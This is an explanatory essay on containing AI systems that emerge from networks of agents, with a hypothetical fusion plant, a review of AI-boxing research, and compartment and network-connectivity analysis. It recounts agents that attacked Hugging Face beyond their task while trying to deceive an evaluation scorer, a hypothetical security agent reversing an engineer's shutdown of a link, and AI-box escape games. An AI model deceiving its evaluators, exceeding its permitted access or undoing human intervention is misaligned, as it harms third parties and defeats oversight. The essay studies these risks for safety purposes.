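# Containing and shutting down AI systems that emerge from networks of narrow AI

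## What is an emergent AI system, and what would it mean to contain it?

An emergent AI system is a group of AI components that acts as one system and has abilities that no component has alone, although nobody designed the group as a whole. Containing, or "boxing", an AI system means restricting what it can affect or communicate with, whatever its goals are. Researchers first developed containment for a single machine being tested in a laboratory. A group of components is harder to contain because the components may belong to several companies and may already be doing work that people depend on.

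### A fusion plant and its five agents

A hypothetical fusion power station heats hydrogen until it becomes plasma, an electrically charged gas. Magnets hold the plasma in place while atomic nuclei merge and release heat. Five AI agents, each from a different supplier, help run the plant. One forecasts electricity demand and prices. Another controls the plasma by adjusting the magnets many times a second. A maintenance agent reads the plant's sensors and schedules repairs, a trading agent sells the output on the power market, and a security agent watches the computer network and blocks traffic that looks like an intrusion.

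At first the agents work separately. Engineers then connect them because the trading agent needs the plant's downtime schedule, and repairs cost less when power is cheap. After some months, the trading agent routinely sends requests to postpone inspections, the maintenance agent grants most of them, and the plasma-control agent receives targets that vary with the day's prices. The security agent's model of normal traffic now includes these exchanges. They determine when the plant runs and when it stops for repair, although no supplier sold a system to do this and no manager ordered one.

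Each of the five is a narrow AI, a system competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Each is also an agent, meaning that it pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or other systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that modern agents often run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and usable for many purposes. A trading agent built on such a model is narrow only in its job, because the model gives it a much wider range of abilities than the job requires. If several suppliers build on the same model, their agents may also fail in the same way at the same time.

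### Product, network, general system

Some groups of agents are products that a developer planned from the start. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that writes a financial analysis. Its orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task among other agents, sends one agent to find market news and company filings and has another extract the revenue and income figures. It then passes those figures to an agent that can run code for the trend analysis, and assembles the results. No member could produce the report alone, so the group has an ability that its parts lack. But the developer intended that ability, has a list of the parts, and can test the whole before selling it.

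The fusion plant's agents form a looser network. They coordinate because it is useful, through connections that different people made at different times for different reasons. The network is a modest example of an emergent system, which need not have general abilities. Its new ability is setting the plant's schedule, and it could not write a legal brief or diagnose a patient.

A far stronger claim is that a network of limited agents could form one general system, able to do any task that people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues call this the patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence) hypothesis and warn that people might not recognise such a system at once. The plant could get into serious trouble even if no such system emerged.

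### Harm without a goal

Suppose most postponed inspections turn out to have been unnecessary. Each postponement keeps the plant running, so the forecasting agent, which updates on the plant's record, predicts fewer outages. The trading agent then sells more power in advance. This makes an outage more expensive, so the next request to postpone an inspection comes with a higher price attached and counts for more in the maintenance agent's calculation. Every agent performs well by its own measure, but the loop gradually reduces the plant's safety margin, even though no agent was programmed or trained to do that. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because the loop exists only while they are connected.

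*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats failures like this as a separate class. Coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades can arise from interactions among agents, even when no single agent is faulty and there is no outside attack. The paper advises companies that deploy agents to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. Tomašev and colleagues add that when many contribute to an outcome, it is hard to trace who or what is accountable for it.

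There is more theory about such failures than evidence of real accidents. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged the empirical evidence from deployed systems to be limited. Their example was of agents that mismanaged a shared resource because individual incentives conflicted with the common good. In July, Casper and colleagues also cited Microsoft's tests of many agents interacting at scale, which identified risks that appear only at the network level, such as false information that grows as agents pass it along.

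An engineer at the plant notices the missed inspections and cuts the link between the trading agent and the maintenance agent. The security agent, whose task is to protect normal traffic from unusual commands, classifies the engineer's command as an intrusion and restores the link. This looks like resistance from the control room, but the agent is only applying the rule its supplier gave it.

### Loss of control, accidental and adversarial

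Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Read strictly, this definition would exclude the plant, since neither the five agents in their jobs nor the network they form is a general-purpose system. For a network of narrow AI, it makes sense to drop the general-purpose requirement and keep the rest. The condition about regaining control is the harder one to meet. An agent that misbehaves until someone restarts it has malfunctioned, but this is not a loss of control.

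Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the literature, found no consensus on how to define loss of control, and proposed a scale based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. The lowest level, "deviation", causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. Trouble at a single power station would probably count as a deviation. If the same five products ran most of a country's power stations, the trouble could reach the bounded level.

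The cause of a loss of control matters as much as its degree. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial loss of control, in which an advanced AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, which has structural causes. Agents may interact faster than people can intervene. They may compete automatically for a resource, such as energy or the cash in a financial market, and exhaust it before anyone reacts. Or people may depend on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to manage without them, or can no longer agree to switch them off. Bengio and colleagues call this last case passive loss of control and distinguish it from the active scenarios that are their main concern, so the two works share a definition but cover somewhat different cases.

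Gruetzemacher separates accidental dynamics from adversarial systems because they need different responses. Accidental dynamics stop once someone breaks the coupling between the parts, so they call for circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that slow or halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading after a sharp fall. An adversary adapts to whatever its overseers do, so the response has to escalate, and even a contained system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. At the plant, a lasting cut between the trading and maintenance agents would end the inspection loop. If one of the agents had been working against the staff, the same cut would mainly have alerted it that the staff had found out.

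Gruetzemacher concedes that the two kinds can overlap, as with the security agent, whose behaviour looks adversarial but has an accidental cause. The staff would have to choose a response before they knew which kind they faced.

Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of loss of control. Some of those cited by Bengio and colleagues think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found the scenarios only weakly plausible, but still concluded that regulators should keep monitoring the capabilities that would enable them. The capabilities Bengio and colleagues have in mind include deception, evasion of oversight and self-replication. The inspection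 loop needs none of these. Accidental loss of control requires much less capable systems, so someone who thinks rogue AI is far-fetched can consistently worry about it. Stix and colleagues similarly argue that plain malfunctions could still set off a loss of control even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

### What a box is for

The idea of boxing grew out of the adversarial worry. In *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002), Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued against people who thought that a highly intelligent machine would be harmless if it could only exchange text with a human guard. He claimed that a mind well beyond the human level could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. To test this, he staged a role-play in which one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who can let it out. According to *I played the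 AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a forum post by a player who gave in, the two converse for two hours, the AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded gatekeepers to release him although they stood to gain money by refusing, and that other players later repeated the result. These games are slight evidence about machines, since both players were human volunteers, but they do show that a guard who can release an AI is one of its possible escape routes.

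A natural response is to restrict how the system can communicate. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines various methods of controlling an oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. People will still act on those answers, and the paper concludes that even this restricted design presents considerable challenges.

Babcock and colleagues moved the discussion towards ordinary computer security. They say a container has to stop an AI system from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keep researchers' observations during a test trustworthy. They illustrate the need with a very capable system whose only objective is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, which can set the score directly. A system that discovered the same bugs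 might go on to find flaws in the software around the game and end up running code on the server, still with the sole objective of a higher score.

The familiar tool for preventing this is a sandbox, a closed computing environment with restricted inputs and outputs. Babcock and colleagues want containment to also include several layers of defence around the sandbox and measures such as logs that the system cannot alter.

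Using any of these boxes requires knowing which system to put inside. Babcock and colleagues wrote that the first system with human-level general intelligence may come as a surprise, from a design meant for a narrower range of tasks, and that the experiment might then run without suitable safeguards. With an emergent system the surprise comes even later, because the parts are in use before anyone knows they form a whole.

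A box also leaves the system inside it running. A system has the separate property of interruptibility if overseers can stop it safely and it does not learn to prevent them. Casper and colleagues also ask that operators be able to pause an agent, redirect it and reverse its actions, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. What stopping safely requires depends on what the software controls. Some machines have a safe state, a condition in which they can remain without causing harm. A lift standing at a floor with its doors open is in a safe state, but an airliner at cruising height has to land first. Stopping a machine that is safe at rest can still cause harm if people depend on it. Electricity supply, for example, is critical infrastructure, a service whose interruption endangers lives or the economy.

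The plant's operators therefore have to work out where they could put a barrier, given that the agents are useful largely because they are connected. They also have to work out what to monitor continuously to notice that five products have begun to act as a single system, and how they could then stop that system without cutting off the homes and hospitals the plant supplies.

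## How could a general system form out of many narrow ones?

Researchers on AI safety have mostly assumed that the first AGI will be a single system, built by one developer who can test it before release. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that it might instead be a patchwork of agents, none of which is general on its own. Each task would go to whichever agent could do it best, and agents would split up the tasks that none of them could do alone. The network's abilities could then grow without any single agent improving.

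Narrow AI agents could combine into a general system in the way that people do in a research institute or a financial market. In a research institute, people divide up a problem that no single scholar could solve. In a financial market, buyers and sellers follow their own interests, and prices combine information that no single trader has. A system that formed like a market would be harder to contain, because its members need not share a goal or even know about one another.

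"Less than general" systems range from a program that reads invoices to a large language model that can discuss almost any subject. Tomašev and colleagues call the skills of current models patchy because a model can reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. A patchwork could therefore consist of narrow AI systems, broad systems with gaps, or a mixture. Evidence about broad systems does not necessarily apply to narrow ones.

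### Comprehensive services and open markets

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that researchers think of AI systems as providers of services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than as minds with goals of their own. One of these services would be developing new services. Drexler reasoned that building an AI system is a series of tasks, which AI can increasingly automate. A collection of services that can produce any service it lacks has no fixed limit to its range, even if each service does a bounded job. He called the end point Comprehensive AI Services. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he remarked that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI.

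Drexler meant this partly as reassurance. He argued that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent pursuing one goal, that people can guide the development of each service, and that collusion among highly capable question-answering systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. He also listed risks and wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study. Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with that open question. They worry most about networks that form spontaneously, because a developer who sets out to build a modular AGI at least has the chance to add safeguards.

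They also cite *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence* (2019). Montes and Goertzel wanted AI to be decentralised because they objected to the dominance of a few large companies. They proposed an open market in which AI programs from many developers could trade services with each other. This market looks a good deal like the environment in which a patchwork AGI might form.

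### From separate skills to a working whole

A patchwork needs agents with different skills, and cost is one reason such agents exist. Running the most capable model on every task would be far too expensive, so companies buy cheaper agents that are good enough for a particular job. Developers also surround each model with scaffolding, software that gives it tools and a set order of steps suited to one field. This often makes the agent worse at other things, so two agents built on the same model can have different specialities.

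In the earlier financial report example, a developer chose the four agents and connected them. Suppose instead that a single agent receives the request. It can write a summary, but it cannot search company filings, extract the figures or run code. It first has to discover agents that can, perhaps through a directory that lists agents by skill. Then it has to delegate, handing over each piece of work in a form the other agent can act on and getting back a result it can use. If the agent that extracts figures cannot read a scanned page, it may pass the page to another agent, and the agent that took the request might never learn of it.

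The extracted figures can stay in a database that other agents search, so a later request about the same company starts from work already done. This shared memory outlasts the agents that filled it. Agents that return good results also tend to get more work from the same partners. Over time, some of them may form a stable sub-network with heavy traffic between its members. Tomašev and colleagues call this an "intelligence core". If the sub-network then finds an agent that knows company law, it can also draft a regulatory disclosure.

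The fusion plant's maintenance agent could follow the same path. If a cooling pump vibrated oddly, it might consult a diagnostic agent run by the pump's manufacturer, and that agent might consult a bearing supplier. After a year of such exchanges, the system that decides when the plant stops for repair would extend well beyond the plant.

A network could acquire one new ability after another through these steps and still not become general. Tomašev and colleagues would apply the term only to a network that routinely solves tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general intelligence. A network could improve at finance or maintenance for years without getting close to that standard.

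Agents from different suppliers can cooperate like this only if their messages follow a common format. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in 2025, covers communication between agents and lets each agent publish a description of what it can do. Connecting 50 agents to 200 tools could take 10,000 separate connectors. With a shared standard, each agent and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 250. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such protocols may do as much for general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

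A network's abilities might also jump suddenly. Suppose a network has a competent agent for 90 out of 100 kinds of task, but its orchestrator picks the right agent only half the time. If a wrong choice always fails, the network completes about 45 tasks in every 100. Installing an orchestrator that always chose correctly would immediately raise this to 90. Tests of the individual agents would give the same results before and after. Tomašev and colleagues add that an automated process, as well as a person, might introduce such an orchestrator.

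Narrow AI agents may not need a central coordinator to work together. An agent that lacks a skill can ask another agent directly, or buy the service in a market if it can find a seller. In that case, no agent or person needs to see the whole task.

People could supply some of the missing skills. A network's agents might hire an electrician to replace a part while they set the objectives and coordinate the work. Tomašev and colleagues would call this a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. They concede that human participation can make calling the network an AGI trivial, since a network that includes people can do what people do. They care about how much the people do and whether those people have any say over the objectives.

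How quickly this happens depends on how cheaply agents can replace human work. Firms that adopted electricity or computers often saw their measured productivity fall while they reorganised, and rise only later. If agents remain awkward to deploy, the network will stay sparse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if standards remove most of that difficulty, connections could multiply faster than anyone builds the safeguards.

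### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 more than a thousand AI agents began working together, although their developer, OpenAI, had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using a test called ExploitGym. In it, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI, where they worked for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

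OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. Some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as specified. On 8 July an agent with one of these tasks left a request for help in a shared service that the agents used to install software. Others found it and started posting too. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to this unsanctioned board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attack had reached parts of its production systems. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorisation.

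The evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the specified weakness. But after reading a paper about the test, they inferred that an automated scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained that way. Much of their later work on the board was aimed at deceiving this scorer, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all of those active on the board took part anyway. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

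METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. METR concludes that the attack seemed primarily an effort to understand the scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because most attackers showed both interests and METR found the two hard to separate.

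The agents on the board soon organised themselves. One with an unusually large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had founded the board, since both had the same task. It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents adopted words for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. At least two separately invented personal mailboxes, and others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

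The board started with no orchestrator, but several of its members later took on that role. It also served as a shared memory, since an agent's notes remained for others to use after its run ended.

The group achieved some things that a lone agent could not. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot watch what the scorer does next. On the board, an agent could leave behind a program that reported to the others when the scorer ran. Several early attempts showed little more than that the method worked, but one later revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agent that ran such an experiment risked failing its own task for information it would never see. Some agents recruited volunteers from among those with little budget left. METR judges that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's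 milestones alone.

Much of the coordination was poor. One agent announced a risky step and gave others about 40 seconds to object. Another confidently predicted when the agents' computing environments would next reset, but was wrong. In the period that METR examined, the group never found a general way to get past the scorer it imagined. METR could not determine how much of the cooperation helped the agents and how much distracted them.

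These were also powerful general agents, not narrow ones. About 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as highly capable and comparable in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because the agents were instances of the same model working on similar problems. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. It later found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels, and that agents had been using makeshift message boards since May.

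Five products from different suppliers would share few of these advantages. The division of labour in the incident also depended much more on circumstances, such as how much budget an agent had left, than on differences in skill. The incident is therefore strong evidence that capable agents can organise themselves against their developer's intentions, but weak evidence that narrow agents can combine into a general one.

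METR's account has limits. OpenAI defined the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that these agents may have made the coordination sound more impressive than it was.

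OpenAI regards the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. Both views can be right, because impossible tasks seem to have driven the agents to the board, but agents outside a laboratory will also meet tasks they cannot complete.

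### Moltbook and the people behind the agents

Moltbook, a public website that opened in late January 2026, seemed to show AI agents forming a society of their own. It was a forum meant for agents, with people as spectators. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate its owner's computer and accounts. Within days the site claimed about 1.5 million agents, and posts in which they appeared to found a religion attracted wide attention.

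Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database exposed. The records linked the 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. The site could not check whether an account belonged to an AI, so people could post as agents. Owners could also tell their agents what to write. Moltbook showed how quickly people will connect agents to a shared channel, but it provides little evidence of what agents do unprompted, because readers saw only the posts. By contrast, METR's investigators could trace almost any message they examined to the agent that wrote it and read the reasoning behind it.

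### Whether groups outperform their members

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a controlled comparison between a group and a single agent, which neither episode provided. On an internal test of research questions, a lead agent that sent out several subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent running the lead agent's model. But the report also notes that multi-agent systems process about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, against about four times for single agents, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

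*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of a larger budget. It compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team, using models from three developers on four sets of tasks, in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central orchestrator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. The benefit of adding agents tended to disappear once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks.

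A chain of narrow systems can lose something important at every handover. If each of ten handovers preserves what matters 95 per cent of the time, and nobody checks the results, the chain succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. An orchestrator that checks the work can catch some of these errors, but checking uses up part of the budget.

Groups of agents often do worse than a single agent, which is a fair criticism of the patchwork hypothesis, but the hypothesis does not require groups to do better on average. A network with a good orchestrator could give a step-by-step problem to one agent and assemble a team only where a team helps. The orchestrator would have to recognize which tasks benefit from a team, including kinds of task it has not handled before. The experiments do not show that such an orchestrator exists.

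### Would a single model get there first?

Single models are improving so quickly that one may become general before a patchwork of narrow systems does. When Tomašev and colleagues made their case, they noted that most models could not handle software tasks longer than three hours. This figure uses METR's measure, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A model that can do most of the work itself needs less help from specialists, which fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that strong single agents gain little from a team.

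Tomašev and colleagues argue partly from economics. Even if the best models become much cheaper, a specialist may still cost slightly less, so businesses will keep buying specialists for routine work. That explains why networks of agents would persist, but not why a network would become general before a single model did. On present evidence, a single general model looks more likely to come first.

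Whether a single general system or a network of narrow ones comes first matters less for containment. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people will need to understand how groups of agents behave in either case, because general systems will interact too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had broad abilities, and connecting them still produced results that one agent alone probably would not have reached.

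Another criticism is that "emergence" is only a grand name for software integration. Programmers have always combined programs into larger ones that do more than their parts, and Drexler described the services model as consistent with ordinary software engineering. This criticism is correct for a product like the planned financial report.

The Hugging Face incident does not fit that description, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, and nobody had specified the board or the assignments that agents gave one another. The fusion plant falls in between, because its engineers connected the agents deliberately but nobody planned the schedule. The engineers could draw a diagram of the connections they made. But if the maintenance agent had since started to consult agents at other companies, the diagram would be out of date, and the engineers might not know it.

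## Where would the box go around a network?

No single barrier could enclose a network like the fusion plant's, because nobody has a reliable list of what belongs to it. Barriers would have to go between individual agents, between groups of agents, and between the agents and the machinery, markets and people they affect. Every barrier would also make the network less useful. Most published designs for boxes avoid these difficulties because they are meant for a single system in a laboratory.

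### Boxes for a single system

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for a container for an AI system. It should block every input and output channel that the developers did not intend, and it should keep logs and debugging information out of the system's control. It should support tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down if it behaves abnormally, and the system should be unable to remove them or study them in detail. Developers should be able to repeat a test exactly and get the same result, and to restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. Tests that run at the same time should be unable to pass information to each other.

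Airgapping, which means physically disconnecting a computer from outside networks, helps mainly with the unintended channels. It does not protect the logs or prevent lasting changes to the hardware. Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, though they thought developers could build such software mostly from existing tools.

A year later, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) divided containment into seven problems. Developers have to model the threat, meaning the goals and abilities the system might have, and decide how much convenience to give up for security. They have to choose concrete mechanisms, such as virtual machines, and keep sensitive information, including details of the container, away from the system. They have to prepare staff for the system's attempts to manipulate them, and design tripwires.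 They also have to ensure graceful degradation, so that one broken part does not open the whole container. The guidelines recommend layers of dissimilar mechanisms, because every major sandboxing product the researchers checked had had a critical flaw within the previous two years.

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, collected more than 50 ideas for containing an AI and sorted them into four levels, modelled on the defences of a nuclear power plant. A reactor's physical design limits the chain reaction, and monitoring systems shut the reactor down if the reaction starts to run away. If that fails, a concrete building holds in radioactive material, and a location far from large cities limits the harm if some gets out. For an AI, the levels are a design that fails safely, early detection of a system turning against its owners, isolation from the outside world, and last-resort measures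 against a system that has escaped. The box, which provides the isolation, is only one of the four levels. Turchin thinks that anyone who needs it has probably failed already, and that it might offer a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

If four independent levels each fail one time in ten, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. Turchin acknowledges that Yudkowsky objected to multiplying probabilities like this. One reason may be that an AI that can get past one level can probably get past the others too. Levels can also fail together without an adversary. If the plant's agents and the software that checks them all run on the same language model, a single blind spot in that model could affect several levels.

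### Assumptions that an emergent system breaks

In a laboratory, developers build the container and then start the system inside it, but the plant's agents had already been exchanging requests for months when an engineer noticed the missed inspections. By then even a reset would be difficult. The staff could reinstall the supplier's original version of the maintenance agent, but its repair records would still contain months of postponed inspections, and the trading agent would keep requesting more postponements.

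A container also needs a boundary. If the staff draw it around the plant's own network, they may leave out part of the system that decides on repairs, which may by now include agents at other companies. If they draw it around every agent involved, it has to include those companies too and expand whenever an agent finds a new partner. Turchin accepts that his scheme would not work for distributed, swarm-like systems. Babcock and colleagues expected most sandboxing methods to be unsuitable, or to need considerable adaptation, even for a single AI running on a cluster of computers in one data centre.

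A laboratory usually has one owner, who can read every log and rerun every test, but at the plant five suppliers each hold part of the record. Engineers trying to reproduce an odd decision would need all five to restore the versions that were running at the time, and one supplier may have updated its model overnight. The 2017 guidelines also rely on a small group of carefully screened and trained people to deal with the AI directly. A network's outputs reach power traders, repair crews and engineers at other companies, and no single employer could train them all.

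Boxing assumes that people can wait before acting on a system's outputs, which is perhaps the hardest assumption to give up. Researchers can study a boxed system for weeks without acting on anything it produces, but the plant's agents have to adjust magnets, sell electricity and schedule repairs. Turchin suggests rationing the use of a very capable AI. If each use carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, 1,000 uses give about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. At that error rate, an agent that made 1,000 decisions a day would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30 days without a catastrophic error. Turchin therefore recommends narrow AI for every task it can handle, but this helps less if the narrow systems then combine.

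### Barriers on the connections

Tomašev and colleagues describe one way to contain a market in which many agents trade services. Each agent would run in its own sandbox, inside a larger shared one that separates the market from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. The proposal depends on an operator setting the rules before the agents arrive. The owner of an existing network would have to add these barriers link by link, and could do so only where it had authority.

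A local sandbox keeps an agent from altering the computer it runs on or reading other programs' files. Tomašev and colleagues would also require an agent to pass local safety checks before dealing with the rest of the market. But a sandbox has to let some messages through for the agent to be useful, and a request to postpone an inspection is a legitimate message. So all five sandboxes at the plant could work flawlessly while the inspection loop kept running.

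The outer sandbox controls contact between the network and the outside world. Sealing it completely would give strong protection, but the agents could then affect nothing outside it. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a permeable version, in which the operator defines, monitors and gates every channel. Agents would get outside data through approved interfaces instead of browsing the web, and people would check payments, messages and code before any of these took effect.

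These gates block channels that nobody has approved, but they are less effective against harmful material in approved ones. In an attack known as indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or database so that an agent reading it mistakes it for an instruction. The operator can filter incoming text, but the filter has to distinguish instructions from information in ordinary language, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

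Compartments divide the network internally. In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent that runs code cannot directly call an agent that provides access to data. It has to go through a gateway, a monitored point that all traffic between the two compartments must pass through. The operator makes the gateway slow and demanding to use, so that it is harder for agents to combine their skills unnoticed.

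At the plant, a gateway between trading and maintenance could pass on the downtime schedule, which the trading agent needs, and block any request to change it. This would remove the main link in the inspection loop, but the loop might persist. The maintenance agent also checks power prices to find cheap times for repairs, and high prices alone could still lead it to wait.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its job requires. Tomašev and colleagues would have each agent register a role, such as data analyst, and the market would use that role to limit which services the agent may call and which database tables it may read. A maintenance agent could then not place orders on the power market, even if its underlying model were capable of it. The weakness is that permissions are set for each agent separately, but agents pass work to one another. If one agent may read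 the plant's fault records and another may write to outside companies, together they can send those records out without either exceeding its role.

Every agent, including any created by other agents, would also have an unforgeable identifier, recorded in a central directory and tied to a legally responsible owner. Verified identities stop one agent from posing as another and help investigators trace a harmful outcome to a company, but they do not show whether a request is wise. For example, the trading agent's requests to postpone inspections would all carry a valid signature.

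Caps limit how much computing power a group of agents can use and how fast agents can create new ones. Tomašev and colleagues would impose quotas and quarantine automatically if monitoring showed a jump in computing power use, the rate of agent creation, or success rates on test tasks. These measures address sudden growth, but a cap on numbers alone would miss the arrival of a better orchestrator and the inspection loop, which needs no extra resources.

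Tomašev and colleagues see a possible advantage in having many places to intervene. An overseer can regulate the messages that pass between agents instead of having to work out what is going on inside one large model. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, holds that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. The advantage of regulating messages depends largely on whether people can read them. A gateway can check a request that consists of a date and a pump number, but it can do much less with the very terse messages that METR saw agents exchange during the attack on Hugging Face.

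### A thousand agents in twenty compartments

Compartments can make a large network easier to monitor. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 agents where any agent may contact any other, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 connections that someone might have to watch. If the agents are divided into 20 compartments of 50, each compartment has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 internal pairs, or 24,500 in all. The other 475,000 pairs can communicate only through gateways, and one gateway for each pair of compartments makes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190. An operator can watch 190 gateways far more closely than 475,000 separate connections.

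Compartments do little good, however, if too many gateways are open. Random graph theory, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi developed around 1960, explains why. Suppose links between agents form at random and each agent has c links on average. While c is below 1, the agents form many small clusters with no path from one to another. Once c exceeds 1, a giant connected group appears, and as c rises a little further, it takes in most of the network.

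Let S be the share of agents in the giant group. An agent is outside the group only if none of its links leads to a member. It has cS links to members on average, and in a large random network the chance of having none is exp(−cS). The share outside, 1 − S, therefore equals exp(−cS), which gives:

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

For 1,000 agents, the formula gives these approximate values:

| Mean links per agent (c) | Total links | Share in the giant group (S) |
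|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | none |
| 1.25 | 625 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 750 | 58% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 94% |

At c = 2, the network has 0.2 per cent of its possible links, yet about 800 agents can reach one another. Cutting links has uneven effects. An operator who removed a third of the links from a network with c = 3 would still leave four-fifths of the agents connected, but removing half the links from a network with c = 2 would bring it down to the threshold, where the giant group breaks up.

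The same reasoning applies to compartments. If agents within a compartment communicate freely, each compartment behaves like a single point. Each gateway connects two compartments, so with 20 compartments, opening 10 of the 190 possible gateways gives an average of one per compartment. Beyond roughly that number, large parts of the network can begin to join up. The threshold is sharp only in very large networks, so it is a rough guide here.

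Real links do not form at random, and a few busy agents can act as hubs that hold a network together with fewer links than the formula suggests. A path between two agents makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, so the giant group can exist without its agents acting as one system. The group shows how far an emergent system could spread through the permitted links.

One shared resource can undo the compartments. If all 1,000 agents can read and write the same database, each of the 499,500 pairs has a path through it that bypasses the gateways. A diagram of permitted messages would not show these paths. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, found one another in a service meant for installing software.

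Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents a fee to add data that largely repeats what a shared database already holds. The fee is meant to reduce clutter, so it would probably do little to stop agents from coordinating through the database, which takes only a few lines of text. Giving each compartment its own copy, which only a monitored process could update, would prevent this, but the agents would lose much of the shared memory that lets one build on another's work.

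### What a tighter box costs

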